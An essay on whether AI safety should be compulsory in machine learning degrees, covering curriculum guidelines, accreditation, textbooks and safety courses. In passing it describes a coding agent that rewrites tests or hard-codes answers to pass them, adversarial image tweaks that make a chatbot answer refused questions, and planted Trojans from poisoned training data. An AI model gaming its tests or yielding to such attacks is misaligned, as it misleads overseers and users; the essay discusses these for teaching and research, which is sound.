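# Should AI safety and risk be a required part of machine learning education?

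## What "AI safety" and "required" mean, and what students must learn now

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data, or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Universities teach it in computer science degrees and, increasingly, in artificial intelligence (AI) degrees. Graduates build systems that screen job applicants, read medical scans and write software. Some researchers and teachers think every student in these degrees should have to learn how such systems can do serious harm and how engineers can prevent it. Others would leave the subject to electives, ethics courses or voluntary programmes outside the degree. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "safety" and "required" can each mean several things.

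### What counts as AI safety

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goals. One part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Existential risk is the most extreme form, the chance that humanity or its prospects will be destroyed. AI ethics is the study of what is right and fair in building and using AI, and much of the work in it is on bias, privacy, labour and power.

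These fields overlap, and four cases show where.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. It scores well on images the hospital held back for testing, then misses sick patients at a second hospital with different scanners. This is accidental harm, so it belongs to AI safety. It is hardly an alignment problem, since everyone wanted the same result and the classifier was not good enough to deliver it. A lecturer could teach the case as an example of generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it was not trained on. The usual advice to test on held-back data would not have caught the fault, because those images also came from the first hospital.

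A bank's loan model is harder to classify. Trained on past lending decisions, it rejects sound applicants from one district more often than equally sound applicants from another. This is primarily an AI ethics case, but it is also a safety case if unfair refusal of credit counts as serious harm, which the definition leaves open to argument. The model may be reproducing earlier decisions exactly as the bank asked, in which case the fault lies in what the bank asked for.

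The third case is a coding agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In training, its developers reward it whenever a program passes its tests. When told to fix a bug, the agent rewrites the tests or adds code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is almost purely a failure of alignment, because the agent pursues the goal its developers measured instead of the one they intended. The damage here is one broken program, but a more capable agent with more access could exploit a more important measure in the same way.

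The last example is a model that answers questions about virology so well that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This is a catastrophic risk from misuse. The model does what its user intends but not what its developers intended, so it meets only half of the definition of alignment. Remedies include testing a model for dangerous knowledge before release, controlling who gets access, and training it to refuse such requests.

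A degree can therefore teach some of this well and leave out the rest. Statistics courses can cover the hospital case, and ethics courses can cover the loan case. The argument for a new requirement rests mainly on the coding agent and the pathogen, which don't clearly belong in either.

### What "required" can mean

An accreditation rule is a condition that a degree must meet for an outside body to approve it. A compulsory course is one that the university requires every student on the degree to pass. A compulsory module is smaller, perhaps a few hours within a course that students must already take. A recommended topic appears in a professional society's guidelines, but departments can leave it out without penalty.

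These kinds of requirement are hard to rank from strong to weak because one that reaches more students may teach them less. An accreditation rule can apply to many universities, but a department might satisfy it with a single lecture. A compulsory course can fill a whole term, though it may apply only to one university's students.

The case for a requirement, in any of these forms, rests on five premises:

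1. People who build machine learning systems need to know how these systems can do serious harm and how to prevent it.
2. Enough of that knowledge is settled for lecturers to teach it and set exams on it.
3. Optional teaching does not reach enough of these people.
4. Compulsory teaching works, and is worth what it pushes out of the degree.
5. Lecturers can teach the subject without imposing one side of a live dispute.

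How much each premise must justify depends on the form of the requirement. The burden described in the fourth premise is small for a two-hour module and considerable for a full course. The fifth premise matters most where students must pass an exam to graduate.

### What the international guidelines ask for

CS2023 is the closest thing to a common standard for computer science degrees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) jointly issued it as the current version of guidelines that go back to 1968. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into 17 knowledge areas and sorts the topics in each by how many students need them. Every graduate should know the CS Core, which takes 270 classroom hours. The KA (knowledge area) Core is for students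 who go deeper into one area, and a department may teach it thoroughly in some areas and skip it in others.

AI gets 12 of the 270 hours, or 4.4%. The previous guidelines, from 2013, gave it ten hours, but departments could omit all of them. Departments were to teach all of Tier 1, which had no AI hours, and at least 80% of the 143 hours in Tier 2, which had all ten. They could therefore drop up to 28 Tier 2 hours, including those on AI.

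Eaton and Epstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, put the new figure at 16 hours. They sat on the committee for the AI chapter, and they include four hours that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. Their breakdown shows where the time goes:

| Unit | CS Core hours | KA Core hours | Tier 2 hours in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | 1 | 1 |
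| Search | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine learning | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | 3 | none |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 10 |

The new unit on applications and societal impact covers a lot in three hours. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter from a committee led by Eric Eaton, includes at least one worked application, in a field such as medicine or education, and the bias that can enter through its data, algorithm or evaluation. The unit also covers the uses and pitfalls of image generators and large language models, and gives an overview of ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human oversight and regulation, and sustainability. The machine learning unit has its own ethics topic, on biased data and unintended consequences. For departments that want a full machine learning course, the committee suggests 44 hours,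 with four on applications and societal impact spread through the term.

The chapter doesn't list alignment or catastrophic risk as a core or elective topic, though a lecturer who wanted to teach them could fit them under other topics. One core topic is dealing with "underspecified or ill-posed problems", which describes the coding agent's situation fairly well. The electives include inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and the robotics electives include autonomous weapons. But the loan model is the only one of the four cases that students following the core would be sure to study as a harm.

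The rest of the guidelines only partly fill the gap. ACM (2024) lists 18 CS Core hours for the chapter on society, ethics and the profession, up from 11 Tier 1 hours in 2013. The chapter's core topics include attacks on power grids and pipelines, whether a product should be built at all, and the effect of AI applications on "safety of all kinds", but they again leave out alignment and catastrophic risk.

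The security chapter comes closer. Its core has a topic on the new powers that AI gives to attackers, and the pathogen case would fit fairly easily beside it. Its KA Core adds repeatable tests of AI systems, independent certification and unintended consequences. Of everything in CS2023, these topics look most like AI safety as its practitioners understand it. But departments may leave out the security chapter's KA Core, so a student who specialises in AI can graduate without studying them.

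The committee may have omitted safety without considering and rejecting it. Eaton and Epstein explain that the guidelines had to last about ten years, in a field where language models came into wide use between the first draft and the final version, and that the core had to be small enough for the smallest departments. They call the result "one-size-fits-none". When the committee showed AAAI's members a near-final version in October 2023, some complained that it neglected classical methods, others that it looked archaic beside modern deep learning, and others that it lacked emphasis on ethics. The committee responded to the last complaint by adding hours for ethics and societal impact. It also told lecturers to keep the material current themselves, so CS2023 leaves them free to add a lecture on alignment.

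There is also pressure to limit the total number of core hours. Kumar and colleagues record that the core grew from 280 hours in 2001 to 308 in 2013 before they cut it to 270. Adding compulsory hours now would go against that decision.

Eaton and Epstein believe that the guidelines heavily influence degree requirements around the world. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, looked for universities that had applied the guidelines to a whole curriculum and found no record of one. They also mention a 2026 comparison by other researchers in which existing AI courses matched CS2023 well, but that comparison relied only on word counts and similar course names. It seems most likely that the guidelines influence degree requirements without being adopted in full. In the terms set out above, CS2023 is a list of recommended topics, even where it uses the word "must".

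### Accreditation rules

ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, has more leverage, though universities choose whether to seek its accreditation. In its general criteria for computing, it already expects graduates to recognise their professional responsibilities and to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles. AI safety is one of many subjects a program could teach to meet this expectation.

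ABET is developing criteria for AI degrees and released a draft for comment on 24 October 2025, according to its *Proposed Changes*. CSAB (2026), the organisation that leads on computing within ABET, reported that the computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026. A final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect from Fall 2027 if it passed. They are still listed as proposed changes in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* for the 2026–27 cycle.

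The new criteria apply to computing degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in the title. According to CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), they add one learning outcome to the general five, requiring graduates to be able to apply AI theories, models and techniques to design, implement and evaluate solutions to complex problems. An examiner could interpret "evaluate" to include safety testing, but a department could meet the outcome with accuracy scores alone.

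A second proposal, described in a separate notice (CSAB, 2026), would reach many more students because it would change the general criteria, which cover every accredited computing degree. It would add the responsible use of AI to the computing topics in the curriculum. "Responsible use" could include the misuse of powerful models, or it could mean only a class on when students may let a chatbot write their code. The proposal is open for comment for a year, and ABET will not take final action before Fall 2027, so anyone who wants safety in the accreditation rules still has time to argue for tighter wording.

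### What American AI degrees require

Guidelines and accreditation rules show what outside bodies ask for, but the best evidence of what departments actually require is the survey by Muzny and colleagues, which aimed to map every undergraduate AI programme in American computing departments. Their software searched for department websites and used a language model, DeepSeek, to pick out degree pages and required courses. About a third of the links the software first found were wrong, so people checked and corrected them, and later verified the type of every programme by hand. The search covered 569 universities and colleges, which produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023.

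By April 2026 the team had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 in late January, and 89 AI minors. Complete requirements were public for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. Of those 66 majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require a machine learning course. Twenty-five of the majors (37.9%) and 21 of the minors (24.1%) require a course in AI ethics or responsible AI. The lower share for minors is unsurprising, since 59 of the 87 name only one specific required course.

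These shares could understate or overstate how much safety is taught. They leave out ethics taught within other courses, known as embedded ethics, which is the approach CS2023 favors. They also count every ethics course, regardless of content. Muzny and colleagues sorted courses by type and did not check whether any covered safety.

An ethics course can do its job well without covering agents that game their tests or models that can output dangerous virology information. It can spend a full term on biased lending, facial recognition, surveillance and the working conditions of the people who label data. Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the steering committee for CS2023, told the reporter Hurley in *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science* that graduates can no longer treat ethical questions as somebody else's job. Asked for an example, he chose facial recognition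 that works badly on non-Caucasian faces because nobody had trained it on them, a problem that belongs in the same category as biased lending.

There are also few AI majors. A Stanford report cited by Muzny and colleagues counted only 104 graduates with American bachelor's degrees in AI in 2023. The number has surely risen, but 56% of the institutions in the survey had no AI programme. Their students learn machine learning, if at all, through an ordinary computer science degree, so a rule that covered only degrees with AI in the title would miss them.

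### What the textbooks contain

Where the rules require little, much depends on the lecturer, and lecturers rely on textbooks. There are specialist books on safety, including one from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, but a student in a standard course is more likely to own one of four general textbooks, which differ a good deal.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give safety the most space. In the first chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), they explain that a machine that pursues a fixed objective is dangerous if people have stated the objective wrongly. In the technical chapters, one section covers decisions under unknown preferences, including when a machine would let a person switch it off. Another presents assistance games, in which a machine must help a human whose goals it has to infer. The penultimate chapter, on philosophy,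 ethics and safety, covers weapons, surveillance, fairness and the future of work before it gets to AI safety by name. Students therefore learn alignment as part of the theory they calculate with, which gives it a much stronger position than a closing chapter alone would. Norvig also served on the committee for the AI chapter of CS2023, but none of this became a named topic there.

The deep learning textbooks have less material on AI safety. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) includes a short passage on existential risk in its introduction and ends with a chapter on ethics. That chapter opens with value alignment, and Prince places bias and fairness under that heading, which makes the loan model an alignment problem. Definitions in this field are not yet standard. Because the ethics chapter comes last, a lecturer who runs short of time may well cut it.

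*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has 20 chapters and none on ethics or safety. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, as a way to improve training, but treats their security implications as beyond the chapter's scope. The book's age explains some of this, but *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop, also has 20 chapters and none on either subject. The Bishops mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for bringing a language model's behaviour closer to what people want, as a way to improve the quality of the model's output.

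## The case for teaching safety as core machine learning

The Bishops present reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to get better output from a language model, but a lecturer could also use it to teach safety. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks much of AI safety can be taught this way, as technical material with data, code and measurable results. In 2022 the Center released a free course he designed, Introduction to ML Safety. It gives a good idea of what a required course might contain, although the Center never asked universities to require it.

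### Who the course is for

The Center thought existing material served machine learning students badly, because much of it was reading lists and most of it assumed readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk. The new course assumes only some knowledge of deep learning, basic linear algebra or statistics, and calculus. It has lectures, readings, written assignments and programming assignments. The final section is devoted to existential risk, and its last assignment encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves. In early 2023 the Center ran the course online for eight weeks, at five hours a week.

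The Center hoped the course would become the default for researchers who wanted to work on safety and for undergraduates who wanted to start, and said interested lecturers could teach it at their universities. All of these people have already chosen the subject. Supporters of a requirement also have to show that everyone who builds machine learning systems needs to learn some of it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that developers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. Engineers who think about safety late therefore have to work around a design they can no longer change. The paper gives the example of the internet, which began as an academic tool without security in mind and still needs security patches decades later.

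Hendrycks and colleagues also don't think ordinary software engineering is enough preparation. A programmer can read the rules in a conventional program and correct a faulty one, but a trained model's behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing for more research, and their reasons apply to some graduates better than others. Many graduates will adapt a model that another company trained and will have no say in its early design. They will still choose data, set up tests and decide what to reward, and those choices are enough to cause failures like the hospital's or the coding agent's. Very few will decide who gets access to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

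Knowledge of safety also has limits as a safeguard. The paper describes how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and how two crashes then killed 346 people. Aerospace engineers routinely learn about safety, so the example suggests that training does little good when a company overrides it.

### What students would do

The course follows the four-part scheme of the 2021 paper: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. A section on hazard analysis comes before these and introduces methods that other industries use to study accidents.

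Robustness means that a model keeps working under unusual conditions or deliberate attack. Students write code for adversarial robustness, usually starting with an image that the model classifies correctly. They calculate how the model's error would change with each pixel, then shift each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. In symbols, for a model f and an image x with correct label y, they look for a change δ that makes the loss L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε. In adversarial training, they add the altered images to the training data with the correct labels, so that the model learns to resist the attack.

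The same kind of attack works on chatbots. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, described one to Bello (2024) in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*. His group made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower, and a model given the picture would answer questions its developers had trained it to refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against studying only invisible changes, because real attackers don't need them. Malware, for example, can look as odd as its author likes as long as it gets past the detector.

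Monitoring means spotting hazards, including ones hidden inside a model. Students can practise anomaly detection by training a model on one set of images, then trying to flag images from another set when the two are mixed. A simple method is to treat low confidence in the model's best answer as a warning. The usual measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen normal image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A good detector might have warned the second hospital that its X-rays looked unlike the training images. Another programming assignment covers Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. An infected face recognition system might open a door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

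The alignment part covers hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goal. In one assignment, students use tools for examining a model's inner workings to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethical questions. Proxy gaming, the topic most relevant to the coding agent, happens when a system does well on a measurable stand-in for what people want but neglects the actual goal. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The course suggests comparing a new agent with one that people already trust, because a growing difference in their behaviour may mean the new agent is gaming its score.

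Systemic safety is about the setting in which people use AI. Students learn how machine learning can detect cyberattacks or repair insecure code, since an attacker who controls the surrounding software can misuse even a well-behaved model. The course also covers forecasting, which is meant to help institutions make better decisions about powerful systems.

The boundaries between these parts are loose. Hendrycks and colleagues put honesty under monitoring in 2021, because people cannot easily supervise a model that misreports what it knows. A year later the course put it under alignment. A lecturer could still teach with these categories, but it would be unwise to test students on which topic belongs in which.

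### The weak section on existential risk

An engineer from the oil and gas industry took the course about a month after its release and published a detailed review. The engineer liked the practical approach and the accident models, but found the section on existential risk thin. It repeated earlier topics and quoted famous people who were worried, but gave few concrete accounts of how a machine learning system could cause a catastrophe. The engineer also couldn't see how some of the techniques, such as rotating images during training to make an image classifier more reliable, would help control a far more capable system and prevent a catastrophe.

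Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that the section was unfinished. He agreed that image techniques would not transfer directly, but thought they could show what general robustness requires. A reader of the review argued in the course's defence that it had two audiences, and that a heavy emphasis on existential risk might put off students who had come for the technical content. The engineer answered that it might then be better to cut the section than to quote famous people without going through the arguments.

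The engineer had no experience in machine learning, and the course has had years to improve since. Still, the criticism matters more for a required course than for a voluntary one. Volunteers can look for the missing arguments themselves, but students who must pass the course to graduate deserve to see them in the lectures. A department could also drop the section with little effect on the rest of the course, because anomaly detection is useful to hospitals regardless of concerns about extinction.

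By contrast, the Center's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), still covers opaque models, proxy gaming and adversarial attacks, but adds much more on how serious harm might come about through malicious use, accidents, AI systems that escape control, and races between developers. It also draws on safety engineering, the study of complex systems, and economics, and covers safety standards and international treaties.

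This answers part of the engineer's complaint, but it weakens the claim that the whole subject is machine learning. Hendrycks himself describes safety as a challenge that cuts across disciplines. A machine learning lecturer can mark a programming assignment on Trojans, but may know no more about treaties than the students do.

### How far the comparison with bridges holds

A familiar argument for including safety in core machine learning courses compares the field to bridge building. Civil engineering students learn how to keep bridges from falling down as part of learning to build them, not in a separate elective. On this view, a lecturer who shows students how to train a classifier, but not how it fails, has taught only part of the subject.

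Russell makes a similar comparison with buildings. He told Bello that before 500 people take the lift to the 63rd floor, someone has calculated what loads and wind speeds the structure can bear. Nobody does this for AI systems, and he doesn't think testing can replace it. He partly blames teaching, and said that most graduates of Berkeley, where he is a professor, have never encountered the idea that a program could be correct or incorrect. He made this remark in conversation, without figures to support it, but it suggests that the gap in teaching starts well before AI safety.

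*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes the calculation for a bridge. Engineers model the design on a computer as many small connected pieces and simulate how these deform under load. They look up the strength of the steel and divide it by a safety factor, such as three. If the steel fails at a stress of 300 units, the stress in any piece of a beam may not exceed 100 in any simulation. The margin allows for variation in real steel around its average strength.

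Almost none of this exists for the coding agent. Nobody can look up how strong an incentive it takes to make the agent rewrite a test, so there is no known limit to divide by three. The paper adds that a system that learns by interacting with people creates feedback loops even harder to model than those around a bridge.

Russell accepts much of this. He told Bello that rules for what makes a general-purpose AI system safe are too difficult to write at present. He proposed a few "red lines" instead, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Students could learn that list quickly, but nobody can yet teach them how to guarantee that a system will obey it. His position therefore strongly supports the first premise, that builders need to understand the dangers, but only weakly supports the second, that there is settled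 knowledge to teach.

The comparison holds better for professional habits. Theory alone can't tell a designer how large the safety factor should be, even for bridges, according to *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. Designers rely on a safety culture, which includes the habits and expectations of the people they work with. A degree is an obvious place to start forming such habits, and a lecturer can teach them without a complete theory of failure.

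Following the engineering model too closely is risky. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering leaves out projects that a broader definition would include. Russell has also used bridges to make nearly the opposite point. Asked on Unsiloed Podcast's *Episode 40* whether computer science students should take ethics seriously, he said they need to understand more than their technical discipline, partly because some AI systems, unlike bridges, may be starting to take part in democracy.

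### What researchers think, and what they know

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers don't see safety as a distraction, which makes it easier to call it core knowledge. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best known of these surveys in 2023 and published it in 2024. They received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. 70% said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI has changed so much since then that these answers are now mainly of historical interest.

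In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked researchers what they knew as well as what they believed. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a safety fellowship.

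Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Agreement extended beyond the few safety researchers, with academics averaging 3.95 on a five-point scale and people in industry 3.71. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to keep it in mind. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

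Before these questions, Field asked how well people knew eight concepts. For seven of them, the table shows the percentage of people who had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it. For the eighth, machine learning algorithms, the figure was zero.

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 58% | 63% |
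| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought further) | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the least error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent how variables depend on one another) | 41% | 44% |

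According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. If the table is correct, that figure is wrong, because 37% must have known at least a little about it.

A third of these researchers knew almost nothing about the alignment problem, which is some evidence of a gap in their education. The real share may be higher, since people interested in safety were probably more likely to answer. But the survey measured familiarity with terms, and an engineer can build a safe X-ray classifier without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition. Field didn't test whether anyone could recognise a model that fails on new scanners or an agent that games its tests.

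He also found that the least concerned people knew the least about safety, and he concludes that communication should start with the basic concepts. Teaching might make people more concerned, but it is just as possible that concerned people read more about the subject. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. These gaps are a reason to teach safety and practical machine learning together, whether knowledge affects concern or concern affects what people learn.

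Neither Grace nor Field asked whether universities should teach safety, let alone require it. A researcher could easily want more money for specialists without wanting to change the undergraduate degree.

### Whether the field is too young

The most serious objection to the second premise is that lecturers would be testing students on guesses. Some of the field's supporters describe it in ways that support this objection. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a funder's research agenda, says that the development of the most advanced AI "resembles alchemy more than a mature science", and that nobody has a scientific understanding of what makes these systems trustworthy.

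Experts also disagree about what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, so they first measured how often people agreed. They asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

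The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, but overall agreement with researchers outside each pair was no better, at 49%. It reached 68% only where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues selected the benchmark's final 92 comparisons for strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Based on 85 of these, they estimate agreement at 77%, but this applies only to cases where one expert sees a clear winner.

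These figures are less damaging than they look. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal in total. They were also predicting which research would be valuable, and people in established fields are bad at that too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Nobody took this as a reason not to teach machine learning. Students sit exams on results that have lasted, and *TASTE* did not measure whether researchers agree about those.

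There is more agreement about which questions matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a shared list, with chapters on assessing risk and on building trustworthy systems. Its topics include evaluating AI systems, the risk of losing control of them, and ways to check that a system works as specified. A lecturer could use these headings for a syllabus, but research priorities are mostly unsolved problems.

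The usual reply is that universities teach machine learning while it is still changing. The field can change quickly. Russell told Bello that in 2005 a co-founder of NeurIPS proudly announced that the conference had not accepted a single paper containing the word "backpropagation", the method for training neural networks. Seven years later neural networks took over the field, and nearly all of today's leading systems depend on backpropagation. A department that had waited for the subject to settle would have taught no machine learning. If it had instead followed the experts of 2005, it would have left out the most important technique, though its lessons on probability and on testing with held-back data would still be useful.

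It is a good reply, but machine learning earned its place partly because its methods worked before anyone could fully explain them. Safety methods have a weaker record. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep up with adversarial attacks, and Russell's Eiffel Tower example came three years later.

The knowledge that has lasted is mostly about how systems fail and how to measure those failures. An examiner could fairly ask students to build an attack on the X-ray classifier, or to check whether it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Students could also explain why the coding agent's reward led it to rewrite the tests, and suggest a better reward. No examiner could mark an answer on how to guarantee that a much more capable agent will behave, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Several hours of compulsory teaching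 could consist almost entirely of questions whose answers can be checked. A full compulsory course would have to spend much of its time on open problems, and should mark students on how well they weigh the evidence.

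## Whether electives and voluntary programmes are enough

A course built around open problems suits students who have chosen it, and many universities now offer one. In early 2024, one lecturer believed their course was only the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university (*About This Course*, 2024). By spring 2026, other courses included Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) and UMass' *CS 690S* (2026). The third premise is that courses like these still don't reach enough of the people who build machine learning systems.

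### Harvard's course

The best documented elective is Harvard's CS 2881, taught by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. For the Fall 2025 course, 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak capped enrolment to keep discussion manageable and limit computing costs, and in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) he set applicants an entry assignment. They had to replicate a variant of a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The staff chose students by their score, interest and background, and about 65 enrolled.

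That is roughly one place for every four people who filled in the form, though some of the others may have lost interest before applying. The course was also too advanced for beginners. Harvard's course page, *CS 2881R* (2025), lists proofs, probability, information theory and a first course in machine learning as prerequisites. The weekly lectures covered attacks on models, deception, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), economic effects and military uses. Barak called the course a "tasting menu" because many of these topics deserve their own course.

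Students spent much of their effort on experiments. For the midterm, they recreated one of five papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. The final project ended in a short research paper and a poster. In one project on Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) page, students trained 175 copies of a small language model to measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant a Trojan. The Trojan worked half the time when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that level, identical data produced an infected model in some runs and a clean one in others. Another group had five models draft legal complaints for people without lawyers, and found invented case law at rates from 5% to over 30%. A third reproduced Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes name a concept researchers have inserted into its inner workings. Their smaller model did so 20% of the time, and the result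 depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

The students who gave an opinion mostly liked the course. Harvard (2025) received evaluations from 44 of 65 students, and the 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 32 who answered a question about their plans for study or work, 18 said the course had affected those plans "quite a bit" or "very much so". Nearly half the class gave no overall rating, so the average may overstate how much the class liked the course. Several students wanted more technical material, and 10 of 32 found the course easy or very easy.

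One student complained that the course took the industry's current safety work "as gospel", although much of it was speculative, and left too little time to question guest speakers. The same student thought putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Most classmates seem to have disagreed, since 27 of 29 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. That doesn't show that they heard the best objections to what they were taught.

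Barak had raised a related problem himself. A note on the course page described his post at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest and told students whom to contact if it bothered them. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates went to work on safety for OpenAI's competitors. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. By then he had confirmed seven speakers from outside OpenAI, all from other AI companies or AI safety research organisations. These speakers reduced the course's dependence on OpenAI, but probably would not have satisfied the student who wanted more argument about the field itself.

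Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, doubted that the course would have gone as well for undergraduates. The staff put little weight on grades, enforced the reading lightly, often gave loose instructions, and relied on students to engage in good faith. Some undergraduates did take the course, and one senior told future students that a little Python was enough preparation. But these undergraduates had passed the entry assignment, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary compulsory class would respond.

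Barak taught the course again in Fall 2026, and the students who wrote up the lectures included sophomores and juniors. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had spoken about attacks on models in 2025, had a session on what models can do in cybersecurity. The class on AI that improves itself came two weeks earlier in the term. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lectured on grading and reward hacking, the coding agent's problem.

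### Other courses

Aaron Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, has much less to do with current events. One of its first topics is reinforcement learning from human feedback as a problem of combining people's preferences. Suppose three people rank three answers from a chatbot:

- The first person prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
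- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three people compare a chatbot's answers A, B and C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A developer can't train the chatbot on these majority preferences by giving each answer a single score, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. An examiner could set this problem in any year and mark students' solutions, whatever the latest models can do. One of Roth's readings dates from 1955. Much of this material would still be too advanced for a compulsory undergraduate course.

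The University of Pennsylvania also has a course that falls between an elective and a requirement. *Ethical Algorithm Design* (CIS 4230/5230) counts towards the engineering ethics requirement for computer science and several other degrees, and has a midterm and a final exam. Students don't have to choose this course, but they do have to meet the requirement, so it can attract people who would not apply for a seminar on alignment. A department could let a safety course count towards a requirement in the same way, without increasing the number of courses students must take.

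Stanford's CS120 is easier to enter than Harvard's course. In autumn 2024, it offered an optional machine learning refresher class and had weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings (Stanford, 2024). The final project, worth a third of the grade, could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Topics included reward functions, adversarial attacks, interpretability and the supervision of advanced AI. Students from across the university could ask to sit in without credit.

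A seven-week graduate elective at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo involved no programming. Its 35 students worked in seven groups to identify a risk, plan a way to test for it and propose a remedy (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, *Beyond Prompting*, 2026). For the midterm, a group might suggest how to measure a chatbot's tendency to invent facts. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%.

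In the end-of-course survey, 16 of the 19 students who replied said they had at least "somewhat" achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design is effective, but the survey measured only how much students thought they had learned, and 16 students did not reply. A short test before and after the course, in which students diagnosed an unfamiliar failure, would have been better evidence.

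Tan and colleagues also call AI safety education a "core competency", which seems inconsistent with offering it as an elective for 35 people. Most of the courses described here are for graduate students, so people who go straight from a bachelor's degree into a job are likely to miss them.

### Programmes outside the degree

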